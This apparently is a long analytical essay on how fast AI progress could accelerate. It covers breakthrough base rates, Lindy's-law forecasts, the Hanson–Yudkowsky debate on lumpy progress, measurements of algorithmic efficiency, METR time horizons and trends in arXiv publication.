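If automated research sets the speed of takeoff, takeoff can be fast even if every breakthrough is small, as long as progress keeps speeding up research. The random-arrival model leaves out this feedback because it keeps the frequency of breakthroughs constant. If the pace instead starts at one unit of progress a year and rises by half a unit a year for every unit made, the field can cover ten units in about 3.6 years with no single advance larger than 0.1 units. At a constant pace, the same progress would take ten years. The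 last five units take only about 1.1 years.

AI Impacts accepted that a loop like this could look much like a discontinuity from outside, even if each step was only slightly faster than the last. It also noted that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely become strong enough to dominate events, so a forecaster needs a specific reason to expect a dominant one in AI. METR's estimate that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic is one such reason, though it doesn't show how long the loop can last.

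Progress can also speed up without new ideas. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt came to expect faster progress in 2026 than in 2025, partly because companies were about to use much more computing power for training. An earlier timelines model, described in *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*, tried to separate such gains from insights by counting only fundamental advances that improve AI without requiring more resources.

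That separation no longer holds if there is an overhang, because the size of a breakthrough then depends on the resources already available to exploit it. Suppose a new method gains one unit each time developers double the computing behind it. If each doubling requires a year's wait for chips, the method adds one unit a year. If developers already own enough chips for ten doublings, it can add ten units as quickly as they can move it to larger clusters. Modest breakthroughs from years when chips were scarce could therefore understate what a similar idea would do now.

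## How often major AI breakthroughs have come

Nobody has measured how often AI breakthroughs happen. *We're already living in a sci-fi world* recommends forecasting from their base rate rather than from intuition, but says an empirical base rate probably doesn't exist yet because "breakthrough" is such a fuzzy concept. Forecasters have published rough judgements instead, three of which look surprisingly similar.

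In a piece Redwood Research published in November 2025, Greenblatt estimated that a trend-breaking breakthrough comes about once a decade. In July 2025, in the discussion of *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress*, Kokotajlo guessed that there was an 8% chance each year of a breakthrough that would lead to superhuman coders within a year or two, once developers had scaled it up. In May 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used the transformer's age to estimate the wait for an equally revolutionary paradigm.

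If breakthroughs come once a decade on average, the chance of at least one in three years is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%. If the chance is 8% each year, the three-year chance is 1 − 0.92³, or 22%. Alexander's method gives 25%.

| Estimate | What it counts | Within 3 years | Within 10 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, November 2025 | Breakthroughs that break the trend in automating software engineering | 26% | 63% | 95% |
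| Kokotajlo, July 2025 | Breakthroughs that soon lead to superhuman coders | 22% | 57% | 92% |
| Alexander, May 2026 | Paradigms as revolutionary as the transformer | 25% | 53% | 77% |

The agreement over three years proves little, because the estimates count different events. Kokotajlo's definition is much stricter than Greenblatt's. If both rates were right, about five in six trend-breaking breakthroughs would have to produce superhuman coders within a year or two, which neither of them claimed. Alexander's definition doesn't require a break in trend. The transformer's first published gain was small, so someone using Greenblatt's definition in 2017 might not have counted it.

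The numbers are also rough. One reader replied to Kokotajlo that methods such as continual learning would need slow and difficult changes to the model's design, and put the chance at about 0.3% a year for 2025 to 2027, or less than 1% over the three years. Another was more hopeful, noting that companies had already previewed diffusion models, which draft a whole passage at once and then refine it. None of them calculated a rate from past events.

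### How Alexander gets 25%

Alexander starts from past events. His rule is that if an approach has lasted *t* years, the chance of a successor within *x* years is *x*/(*x* + *t*). The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of a successor is 3/(3 + 9), or 25%, within three years and 9/(9 + 9), or 50%, within nine. Deep learning, which he dates to 2010, was 16 years old, so the chance of a successor is 25% within a little over five years and 50% within 16.

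The rule assumes that we are equally likely to be at any point in a paradigm's life, so there is a 25% chance that the transformer is in the last quarter of its life. In that case, its nine years so far are at least three-quarters of the total, so it will last at most 12 years and a successor will arrive within three.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander calls this Lindy's Law and defends it as the default "in conditions of true ignorance." He gives the example of two geysers. According to their signs, one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago. Someone who knows nothing else about geysers should expect the second to erupt much sooner.

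The essay also says that a process will last about as long again "on average", which could refer to the median or the mean. Under Alexander's formula, the median remaining life equals the present age, but the mean is infinite because a few paradigms would last extremely long. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long signs of alien technology might last, works out the case where the mean remaining life is proportional to age. If the two are equal, the chance of a successor within *x* years is 1 − (*t*/(*t* + *x*))². For the transformer, that gives 44% within three years, compared with 25% under Alexander's formula.

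### When the rule fails

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, criticised the same formula, which the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had applied to Broadway plays, the Berlin Wall and the human species. Caves agreed that about half of things in progress are in the first half of their lives. But once we know how old a particular thing is, its chance of ending soon depends on how long such things usually last. The formula is right only if the chance of surviving to a given age halves whenever that age doubles, so that no lifespan is typical.

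Dogs do have a typical lifespan. In 1999, Caves found six dogs more than ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog a 50% chance of living that long, and Caves offered two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined. All six dogs had died by 2008, so Caves would have won every bet.

The rule can also make a wait look too long. In 2008, the Chicago Cubs had not won baseball's World Series for 99 years, so the rule gave them a 50% chance of going another 99 years without a title. That chance would be only 3.5% if each of the 30 teams were equally likely to win each year, and the Cubs did win in 2016.

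AI forecasters aren't truly ignorant either, because they know that the field is growing quickly and that companies can't keep increasing their spending on computing at the present rate for decades. Alexander accepts that understanding a process is better than using his rule. He offers the rule to people who treat AI as a black box, especially those who think that needing a new paradigm puts AGI safely far away. It works well against that argument, because someone who knows nothing about AI has no grounds for ruling out a new paradigm within a few years.

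Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, derive the same formula in a different way. They assume that events arrive at a constant but unknown rate, so every year without an event is evidence that the rate is low. If the first known event was *T* years ago and *n* more have followed, the chance of no events in the next *x* years is (*T*/(*T* + *x*))^*n*. The first event doesn't count towards *n*, because the forecaster chose to start the record there.

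This causes a problem when the record contains only one event, as in Alexander's transformer example. Then *n* is 0, and the formula gives no chance of another event ever happening. Sevilla and Erdil fix this by adding one imaginary event, which gives exactly *x*/(*x* + *t*). They warn that this makes forecasts too aggressive when the record is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait. A sceptic who thinks the next paradigm is very hard to find could reasonably say that nine years is a short record.

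### Six landmarks, four or thirteen

Alexander lists six landmarks that led to modern LLMs: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (an early network with several layers) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. The chatbots came from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. The rule's result depends heavily on which landmark the next breakthrough has to match.

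| The next advance must be as big as | Year | Chance within three years of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 2024 | 60% |
| RLHF and chatbots | 2022 | 43% |
| The transformer | 2017 | 25% |
| Deep learning | 2010 | 16% |
| The multi-layer perceptron | 1967 | 5% |

People disagree about which row applies. According to Alexander, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks that AGI may come from deep learning but not from LLMs, which suggests that the 25% row applies. The critic Gary Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, which may require a bigger change. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) distinguish paradigm shifts as big as the transformer from "standard breakthroughs" as big as the first reasoning models. They scored models on ten human abilities, and GPT-5 reached 57% of the human level, up from 27% for GPT-4. They think ordinary research could close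 most of the remaining gaps, but continual learning would probably take one standard breakthrough. If they are right, the 60% row applies.

Other lists give different counts. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* lists four breakthroughs: deep networks in 2012, transformers in 2017, RLHF in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. These closely match Alexander's last four. The average gap is four years on Freethink's list but about 14 on Alexander's, because Alexander's starts more than half a century earlier. *Why This Essay, and Why Now* (2026) counts thirteen major breakthroughs.

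A looser definition can raise the count much further. In July 2025, traders on Manifold's *When will the next paradigm in LLMs (after reasoning) be released?* put the chance of a new paradigm by the end of 2026 at about 75%. Near-infinite memory for text was one example of what would qualify. The programmer Simon Willison saw an "inflection point" in the models of November 2025, which could suddenly solve much harder coding problems. Willison (2026) attributed this to incremental improvements that had passed a threshold, so the landmark didn't involve a new method. A year later, he published a post called *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*.

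Hindsight affects the lists too. Alexander's list traces the ancestry of LLMs, so it leaves out other approaches. It has nothing between 1967 and 2010. *The Cycle of AI* fills part of that gap with expert systems (which chained together if-then rules) around 1980 and statistical learning around 2000. Each was what people meant by AI at the time. A list made in 1985 would probably have had expert systems near the top and might have left out neural networks.

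This matters most to people who expect AGI to come from something other than LLMs. The breakthroughs that led to LLMs are a poor record for them to use, because the crucial idea for AGI may already have been published without appearing on anyone's list of major breakthroughs.

The sample is also very small. Alexander's list has three more landmarks in the 16 years since deep learning in 2010. From that, Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives a 40% chance of another within three years, or 50% with their imaginary event. But if landmarks arrive at random, three in 16 years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average gap anywhere from 1.8 to 26 years. The chance of another within three years could therefore be anywhere from 81% down to 11%, a range that includes nearly every estimate above.

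### Invention and recognition

People who agree on a list of breakthroughs could still disagree about the dates. Freethink says one could reasonably argue that the mechanisms behind all four of its breakthroughs existed by the 1990s. If breakthroughs are dated by when they were invented, there may have been none since. Freethink also dates RLHF to a 2022 OpenAI paper, but Christiano and colleagues had published the basic method in 2017, using it to teach programs to play video games and control simulated robots.

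People can take years to recognise a breakthrough. One Astral Codex Ten reader left an AI doctoral programme in 2016 thinking that deep learning was a fad, four years after the result that Freethink treats as the start of deep learning. Kokotajlo recalled that in 2020 it seemed obvious that companies would soon turn language models into a popular chatbot. By mid-2022, some well-informed people thought progress had stalled because no such chatbot had appeared. ChatGPT came out a few months later.

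Any list made now may therefore be missing recent breakthroughs. If we account for this lag by dating the transformer from ChatGPT's release in 2022 instead of the 2017 paper, the paradigm is four years old, and the chance that a successor will have a similar public impact within three years rises from 25% to 43%.

Alexander expects the next lag to be shorter. He argues that scaling up took most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT, and that companies now have enough computing power to train a very large model with a new method straight away. This is plausible for a method that runs well on existing chips, but having the chips wouldn't shorten the time it takes to convince a company to use them for the new method.

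The end of a paradigm may be just as hard to date. In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach quotes Altman's bet that researchers will find another design that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on its predecessor. But some companies already use hybrids that combine the transformer's attention mechanism with state-space models, which keep a running summary of a text instead of comparing all its words with each other. If hybrids replace the transformer one component at a time, forecasters may never agree on when the new paradigm began.

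### More researchers and harder ideas

More people work on AI than ever before, which should bring more breakthroughs a year. But researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so later breakthroughs may take more work. Alexander thinks the two effects usually cancel out, so the time between advances stays about constant. But the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI systems are starting to help with research, so he expects the next paradigm to come sooner than his rule predicts.

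The gaps on his own list have shrunk instead, which at face value means that growth has easily outpaced difficulty. But the 43-year gap before deep learning is long partly because the list omits the advances in between. The last gap is short partly because the list includes reasoning models, which Khoja and Hiscott class as a smaller advance than the transformer. There has been no advance as big as the transformer since 2017.

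Another way to test the claim is to measure the wait by the amount of research done rather than in years. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains Davidson's 2021 framework, which treats each year without AGI as a failed trial with an unknown chance of success. Davidson also ran versions in which a trial was a given amount of research or computing. The results depended heavily on such choices. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, but other assumptions he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

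The next table applies Alexander's rule to the transformer, assuming annual AI research grows by 20% a year, under different assumptions about how quickly new paradigms become harder to find.

| Yearly rise in the research needed for a new paradigm | Chance of one within three years |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 30% | 17% |

Alexander's 25% is right if breakthroughs get harder to find exactly as fast as research grows. In this example, a transformer-sized idea would take about five times as much research to find in 2026 as in 2017. Nobody has measured how fast new paradigms get harder to find, and modest errors in either direction would change the estimate a lot.

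One forum reader made a similar adjustment to Greenblatt's estimate. The reader started with one breakthrough a decade at the research levels of 2010 to 2020, then allowed for the larger field and AI's help with experiments. But many newcomers are less experienced and go over old ground. The reader guessed that the next breakthrough would take four to six years instead of eight to twelve. At one every five years, the chance of a breakthrough within three years is 45%.

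The main objection is that most AI researchers aren't looking for a new paradigm. Alexander himself says companies won't risk pursuing one while LLMs keep improving with scale. If scaling stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try existing proposals. Some Astral Codex Ten readers agreed. One thought companies would find continual learning a much more attractive goal if their current approach began to fail. Another thought companies were already trying every approach, though not yet with full effort.

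If the number of people searching beyond LLMs has stayed the same, growth in the rest of the field adds little to the chance of a new paradigm. The search might even have shrunk. Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026) describes an October 2026 study suggesting that a successful approach can draw so much attention that researchers explore fewer alternatives.

Alexander's account of scaling also weakens his rule. If companies start searching seriously for a new paradigm only when LLMs stop improving, one is unlikely to appear before then and much more likely to appear soon after. The date of the next paradigm would depend on when scaling stalls, and the transformer's age would be little evidence of when it will stall.

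### Forecasts revised since mid-2026

Since mid-2026, forecasters have shortened their timelines because of how much AI is speeding up research, not because they expect more frequent breakthroughs. In October, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark moved his expected date for AI that can fully improve itself from 2028 to 2027. According to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026), he relied partly on new mathematical results that looked creative and partly on TasteVal, a test that compared AI with 24 human experts on eight tasks from real AI development. The best model beat the experts at about a thirtieth of their average cost, and AI's score for research judgement had been doubling roughly every three months since December 2025.

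Kokotajlo has moved even further. He is one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's 2027 date for a superhuman AI researcher. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was accelerating research about five months ahead of the schedule in the *AI 2027* scenario. A forecast based on that acceleration doesn't depend on the breakthrough to which Kokotajlo had given an 8% chance per year.

The same acceleration could make breakthroughs more frequent. If AI made the search for new paradigms 1.7 times as fast, which is the AI Futures Project's estimate for AI progress at Anthropic, Greenblatt's rate of one breakthrough a decade would become about one every six years. The chance of at least one within three years would rise from 26% to 40%. But TasteVal measures how well AI designs experiments and interprets the results, not how well it chooses which problem to work on. Finding a new paradigm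 depends heavily on that choice, so AI may speed up work on existing methods much more than the search for new paradigms.

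## How much of AI progress came from a few breakthroughs

A list of breakthroughs depends heavily on who compiles it, so some researchers have instead tried to measure how much each advance contributed to AI progress. It is easier to believe that one more discovery could start a sudden takeoff if a few discoveries produced most past progress than if thousands of small improvements did.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and AlphaGo Zero

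Yudkowsky has argued about this since 2008 with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Hanson also expects rapid change once AI can replace most human workers, but he thinks it will be spread across many AI systems around the world. He argues that one team could get far ahead of the others only if AI progress were unusually lumpy, with a single discovery worth a great deal. Research on innovation suggests that most of the value in a field usually comes from many small advances. Hanson accepts some exceptions, including nuclear weapons and the origin of humans.

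In October 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky thought this was strong evidence for his side, because DeepMind had discarded human knowledge of Go and ended up with a better player, and because the program had improved very quickly without redesigning itself.

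Hanson replied that one large earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often large earthquakes happen. Two large AI advances in a row would be stronger evidence. His reply works if past events have already settled how common large ones are, but they hadn't for AI. Suppose Yudkowsky expects a jump this big every two years on average and Hanson expects one every twenty. The chance of at least one in two years is 63% on Yudkowsky's view and about 10% on Hanson's, so one jump in that time should shift the odds towards Yudkowsky by a factor of nearly seven. Two would shift them by a factor of more than fifty. But Yudkowsky picked the most striking result he could find in a large field, which makes it weaker evidence than this calculation implies.

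### The citation test

Yudkowsky wondered whether anything short of the end of the world would change Hanson's mind. Hanson answered in March 2018 by proposing a test based on citations. Researchers cite important papers more often, so if a few discoveries dominate machine learning, a few papers should get an unusually large share of the field's citations.

According to a paper that had just appeared in *Science*, most disciplines fall on the same curve once you divide each paper's citations by the average for its discipline and year. Hanson predicted that machine learning would look much like other fields. He would have a reason to change his mind if, for example, the top 1% of papers got 12% of all citations in a typical field but 30% in machine learning.

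Nobody appears to have published this comparison, so his prediction remains untested. The test may also be a poor one. Hanson pointed out that citations might reflect only a discovery's rank within its field. A year's best paper would then get the same share of citations whether it was twice or a hundred times as valuable as the next best. He thought this unlikely. But progress probably isn't equally lumpy in mathematics and medicine, so if both have the same citation curve, citations may not measure lumpiness. Hanson suggested that data on the value of patents might be more relevant.

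One of Hanson's readers raised a different objection, that small advances could still add up to a sudden takeoff even if Hanson is right about citations. The reader's example was the atomic bomb. None of the small improvements that led to it produced an explosion alone, but together they took the yield from zero to the equivalent of 22,000 tons of TNT. The papers behind those improvements could have had ordinary citation counts.

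### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in many technologies and measured each one by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equalled. In 2007, for example, the strength of chess programs jumped by a little over five years' worth of progress. In an early write-up, the group had verified about five jumps of more than ten years and knew of several other likely ones. The finished 2020 study covered 37 trends and identified ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, that each brought more than a century's progress at once on some measure. Some of the trends ran for centuries, so the chance of such a jump in any given year was still low.

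The early count leaves out measures that start at zero. When a company makes the first scooter of a new brand, the number of scooters of that brand goes from zero to one, which is technically infinitely many years of progress. General AI would also be the first of its kind, so it might start at a high level on some measure that matters. AI Impacts replied that important abilities nearly always contribute to a broader measure with a longer history. For example, an AI that suddenly transformed the economy would also cause a jump in how well people can turn resources into profit, and jumps in measures like that are rare.

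AI Impacts was also not persuaded that AI would jump ahead because software is easy to copy. A developer can put a new program on a million machines at once, but it usually replaces one that was only slightly worse. This reply has become stronger as AI has spread, because most of the chips that could run a new model are already running a slightly weaker one. The reply fails if the new model is far better than the old one, but in that case the model's quality causes the jump and copying only makes its effects larger.

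AI Impacts had not checked whether AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, was a discontinuity. It may have been one in the ability of a single system to play several games, but that would mean little if nobody had been trying to improve that ability. The group said it would expect more discontinuities in AI if recent progress included a substantial one on a measure that people had already been trying to improve. That is a fair standard, and the data on language models are now good enough to apply it.

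### Measuring better algorithms

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing a newer method needs for the same performance. If a 2015 method needed 1,000 units of computing to reach a certain test score and a 2020 method needed 100, efficiency rose tenfold.

Early measurements mostly supported Hanson. OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) estimated that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image recognition program, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. A 2013 survey by Katja Grace, who later helped to found AI Impacts, covered decades of progress in chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical software. It found that improvements were mostly small and fairly smooth from year to year, but Grace warned that people tend to measure problems on which progress is fast.

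*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) analysed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the computing a language model needed to reach a given performance had halved every eight to nine months, but found that larger models and datasets had contributed more to recent progress than better algorithms had. It estimated that the transformer was worth a 3-fold to 46-fold increase in computing.

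To turn this into a share of progress, researchers use a logarithmic scale, because efficiency gains multiply. If one advance makes training 100 times as efficient and another makes it 10 times as efficient, together they make it 1,000 times as efficient. The first supplied two of those three factors of ten, so it accounts for two-thirds of the progress. Epoch AI estimates a total gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, which puts the transformer's share between 11% and 38% and means that most algorithmic progress came from other advances.

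### Taking a language model apart

Epoch AI compared published models that differed in many ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of each change. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT instead ran controlled experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained a small modern transformer, swapped out one component at a time (a procedure called ablation), and measured how much more computing the altered model needed to predict text equally well.

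They tested five kinds of component, including the optimiser, which adjusts the model during training. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

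The optimiser result is another reason to be cautious about using citations to measure how much a paper contributed to progress. The paper that introduced Adam, a widely used optimiser, is one of the most cited in machine learning, yet the choice of optimiser made less than a twofold difference here.

Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates of the gains from better training data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. This brought the total gain to about 76-fold, still nearly 300 times smaller than Epoch AI's figure.

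The researchers found most of the missing gains by training models of different sizes. The transformer needed about an eighth as much computing as the LSTM to reach an easy level of accuracy, and about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a harder one. Because the advantage grew with scale, they extrapolated it to the amount of computing that notable models used in 2023.

They also calculated the effect of a change in how developers divide computing power between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended that developers put most of their computing power into bigger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers used a model called Chinchilla to show that model size and the amount of text should grow together.

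| Advance | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Advances that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All of these together | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

These figures support Yudkowsky's view much more than Epoch AI's do. Their total is 6.5 times smaller than Epoch AI's, but even if small advances made up the whole difference, the transformer's share would only fall to 59%. Its share of all progress in language models is about a quarter, because the computing used for training also grew about ten-million-fold over the period.

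The 72% depends on a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, while the largest models of 2023 had hundreds of billions. The LSTM may also have done badly partly because researchers have spent far less time learning how to scale it. The team ran no experiments on training data, but Patel and Han argued in September 2026 that most progress in pretraining came from data. If they are right, small advances probably matter more than the table suggests, because developers tend to improve data through many separate changes.

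### When gains grow with scale

When the gain from an advance grows with scale, it is harder to tell one large advance from many small ones. For example, a new design might make training twice as efficient in a small model, with the gain doubling for every tenfold increase in computing.

| Computing used for training | Gain from the new design |
|---|---|
| 1 unit | 2-fold |
| 1,000 units | 16-fold |
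| 1,000,000 units | 128-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used for notable models grew about fourfold a year. At that rate, the gain in this example would double roughly every 20 months. After ten years, it would be about 70 times its original size, even if nobody found another new idea. Progress would look smooth, as Hanson expects, but all of it would have come from a single discovery, as Yudkowsky expects.

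The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method researchers compare against. Gundlach and colleagues imagined a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two, so measured algorithmic progress is zero. Both figures are correct, but only the second is relevant to a company that already uses transformers. Developers with little computing power also gained much less from better algorithms. At a small enough scale, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement that hardware typically brings in the same time.

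In a small test, a breakthrough could even look slightly worse than the old method, and few researchers can afford a large test.

A breakthrough of the same kind could also cause a more abrupt jump if it came later. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer had about a 77-fold advantage with the computing available in 2017. If nobody had invented it until 2023, the first full-sized transformer would have had an advantage of around 350-fold as soon as it finished training. This supports the view that one missing breakthrough would make takeoff sudden, provided the next important idea also works better at scale.

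Automated research could go more slowly if the gains from better algorithms depend on computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough computing power to use them. Automated researchers might then find much better algorithms but have to wait for more chips to get most of the benefit.

### How reasoning models changed the trend

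The data from Epoch AI and Gundlach's team end in 2023, before reasoning models appeared. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress on four measures of capability had sped up since then. It had on three, including Epoch AI's own index and METR's time horizon. On these three, two straight lines fit best, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

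The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to write working code for an unusual machine learning problem, without outside tools. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning, so progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

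Using data up to August 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its index rose 14 points a year for the best reasoning models and 6 for ordinary ones. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, scored 6.6 points above the best earlier model, which equals about 1.1 years of progress at the ordinary models' rate. This was a real jump on a measure that companies cared about, but far below the ten years of progress that AI Impacts counted as large.

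The lead over the old trend then kept growing, reaching about 3.4 years by June 2026. Reasoning models may not have caused all of that lead, but as with the transformer, anyone who judged the breakthrough by its first results would have greatly underestimated it.

Epoch AI's estimates of when progress sped up differ by six months. In its earlier analysis, the index began rising faster in April 2024, five months before OpenAI announced its first reasoning models. METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster that October. The April date may come from the method, which fits a line that can bend but not jump. If scores jumped, the line would have to start bending beforehand to fit the scores on both sides.

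### Longer tasks and wider margins

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In January, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks instead of 170.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
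| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

On the new tasks, the horizon grew about 3.6-fold a year over the whole period and about 17-fold a year from 2024. With steady exponential growth, every row would be about the same. But part of the speedup came from the change in tasks. The new set cut the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR had also timed human experts on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

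The newest models are the hardest to measure. METR estimated in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours, double the previous best. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the margin of error ran from 5 hours to 66. The true change could therefore have been anything from a slight decline to an elevenfold increase. In March, METR (2026) also corrected an error in its method, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. METR now warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

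Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, as of October 2026, the time horizon doubled about every 129 days in METR's fit for models since 2023, with a range from 104 to 158. The rate was almost the same in January, so the time horizon provides no evidence of a further acceleration during 2026. It can't rule one out either, because METR had not published estimates for several of the strongest models. Metavert also reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes as illegitimate.

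Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale used to measure it. A time horizon that doubles every six months is a straight line on a logarithmic scale but a steepening curve on a linear one. Nobody knows how many points on Epoch AI's index correspond to a doubling of usefulness, so an acceleration in the index does not necessarily mean an equal acceleration in usefulness.

### A second acceleration at Anthropic

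METR found that Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Released models alone show a roughly similar speedup. On Epoch AI's index, the top score among Anthropic's released models rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, then by about 22 points a year until June 2026, or 1.7 times as fast.

The industry sped up much less. The highest score from any company rose by about 15 points a year in the earlier period and 18 in the later one, or 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic started the later period three points behind OpenAI and finished it slightly ahead, so catching up explains some of its acceleration. No model had beaten the June record by early August, and including those extra weeks removes the industry's speed-up. Each recent score has a margin of error of about ±3 points, so the data fit either a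 modest acceleration or none.

### What researchers credit

Epoch AI links the acceleration of 2024 to reasoning models but can't isolate a single cause. Within a few months, companies made heavier use of reinforcement learning, trained models to write out their reasoning, and spent more computing on each answer. In another Epoch AI estimate, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, switching to reasoning models was equivalent to using ten times as much computing for pretraining. That gain is larger than any of the small improvements in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations but much smaller than the transformer's gain at 2023 scale. Reasoning models are also considerably more expensive to run.

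The effects of the breakthrough and of extra computing are hard to separate here, because the new method gave companies a new way to use computing. A forum post on METR's January update, *METR Time Horizons*, attributes the faster pace to growth in reinforcement learning and in the computing used to produce answers. It forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of companies' computing. A company that uses 1% of its training computing for reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold without buying any chips, but once the share reaches half, the company can only double it. Epoch AI's index showed no clear slowdown by June 2026, though the forecast allows for one as late as 2027.

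METR attributed the later acceleration at Anthropic mostly to AI's help with research, not to faster growth in training compute. But in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, METR added that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

According to Infobae, METR also warned that growth might have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, in which case a return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration. Such a slowdown seems unlikely for the industry as a whole, because reasoning models had already sped up progress during much of that period. It is more plausible for Anthropic, which released its first reasoning model in February 2025, five months after OpenAI.

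## Whether AI publication is rising, flat or falling

Researchers publish more AI papers every year, and AI's share of research is rising too. It is less clear whether growth is speeding up. The number of new machine learning papers has grown at a steady percentage rate since 2022, but other counts show anything from a slowdown to a doubling in one year.

Whether AI publication is rising, flat or falling depends on the measure. The number of papers can rise while its growth rate stays flat and AI's share of research falls.

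| Year | AI papers | Growth in AI papers | All papers | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | – | 10,000 | 10% |
| 2 | 1,200 | 20% | 13,000 | 9.2% |
| 3 | 1,440 | 20% | 16,900 | 8.5% |
| 4 | 1,728 | 20% | 21,970 | 7.9% |

The number of AI papers rises and its growth rate stays flat, but AI's share of all papers falls because the total grows faster, by 30% a year. A chart of AI papers would curve upwards, since researchers add 200 papers in the second year and 288 in the fourth. People can easily mistake this curve for a rising growth rate.

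### Computer science on arXiv

The most up-to-date counts come from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. Its *Article statistics for 2018* list 38,163 new computer science papers, and its *Article statistics for 2025* list 136,823. *Article statistics for 2020* and *Article statistics for 2022* show that growth was uneven.

| Period | Papers in first year | Papers in last year | Average growth per year |
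|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2020 | 38,163 | 59,288 | 25% |
| 2020 to 2022 | 59,288 | 70,084 | 9% |
| 2022 to 2025 | 70,084 | 136,823 | 25% |

The growth rate of AI publication almost tripled after 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, but that only returned it to its level before 2020. Growth therefore appears to have accelerated if the comparison starts in 2020, but not if it starts in 2018.

These figures cover all of computer science, including subjects that have little to do with AI. They also leave out papers that never appear on arXiv. The count rises when more researchers post there, even if the amount of research stays the same.

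arXiv also has a category called cs.AI, but it is narrower than its name suggests. According to arXiv's *Computer Science* page, it covers AI except for areas that have their own categories, such as machine learning, computer vision and language. Authors choose a main category and can add others, so a vision paper may or may not also appear under cs.AI.

The cs.AI listing had 169 entries in October 2016 (*Authors and titles for cs.AI in Oct 2016*), 1,704 in October 2022 (*Authors and titles for cs.AI in Oct 2022*) and 4,912 in October 2025 (*Authors and titles for October 2025*, 2025). It grew about 47% a year over the first six years and 42% a year over the next three. The category is growing much faster than computer science as a whole, but no faster than it used to. Some of the growth may be relabelling, because an author who once listed a chatbot paper only under language might now add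 cs.AI.

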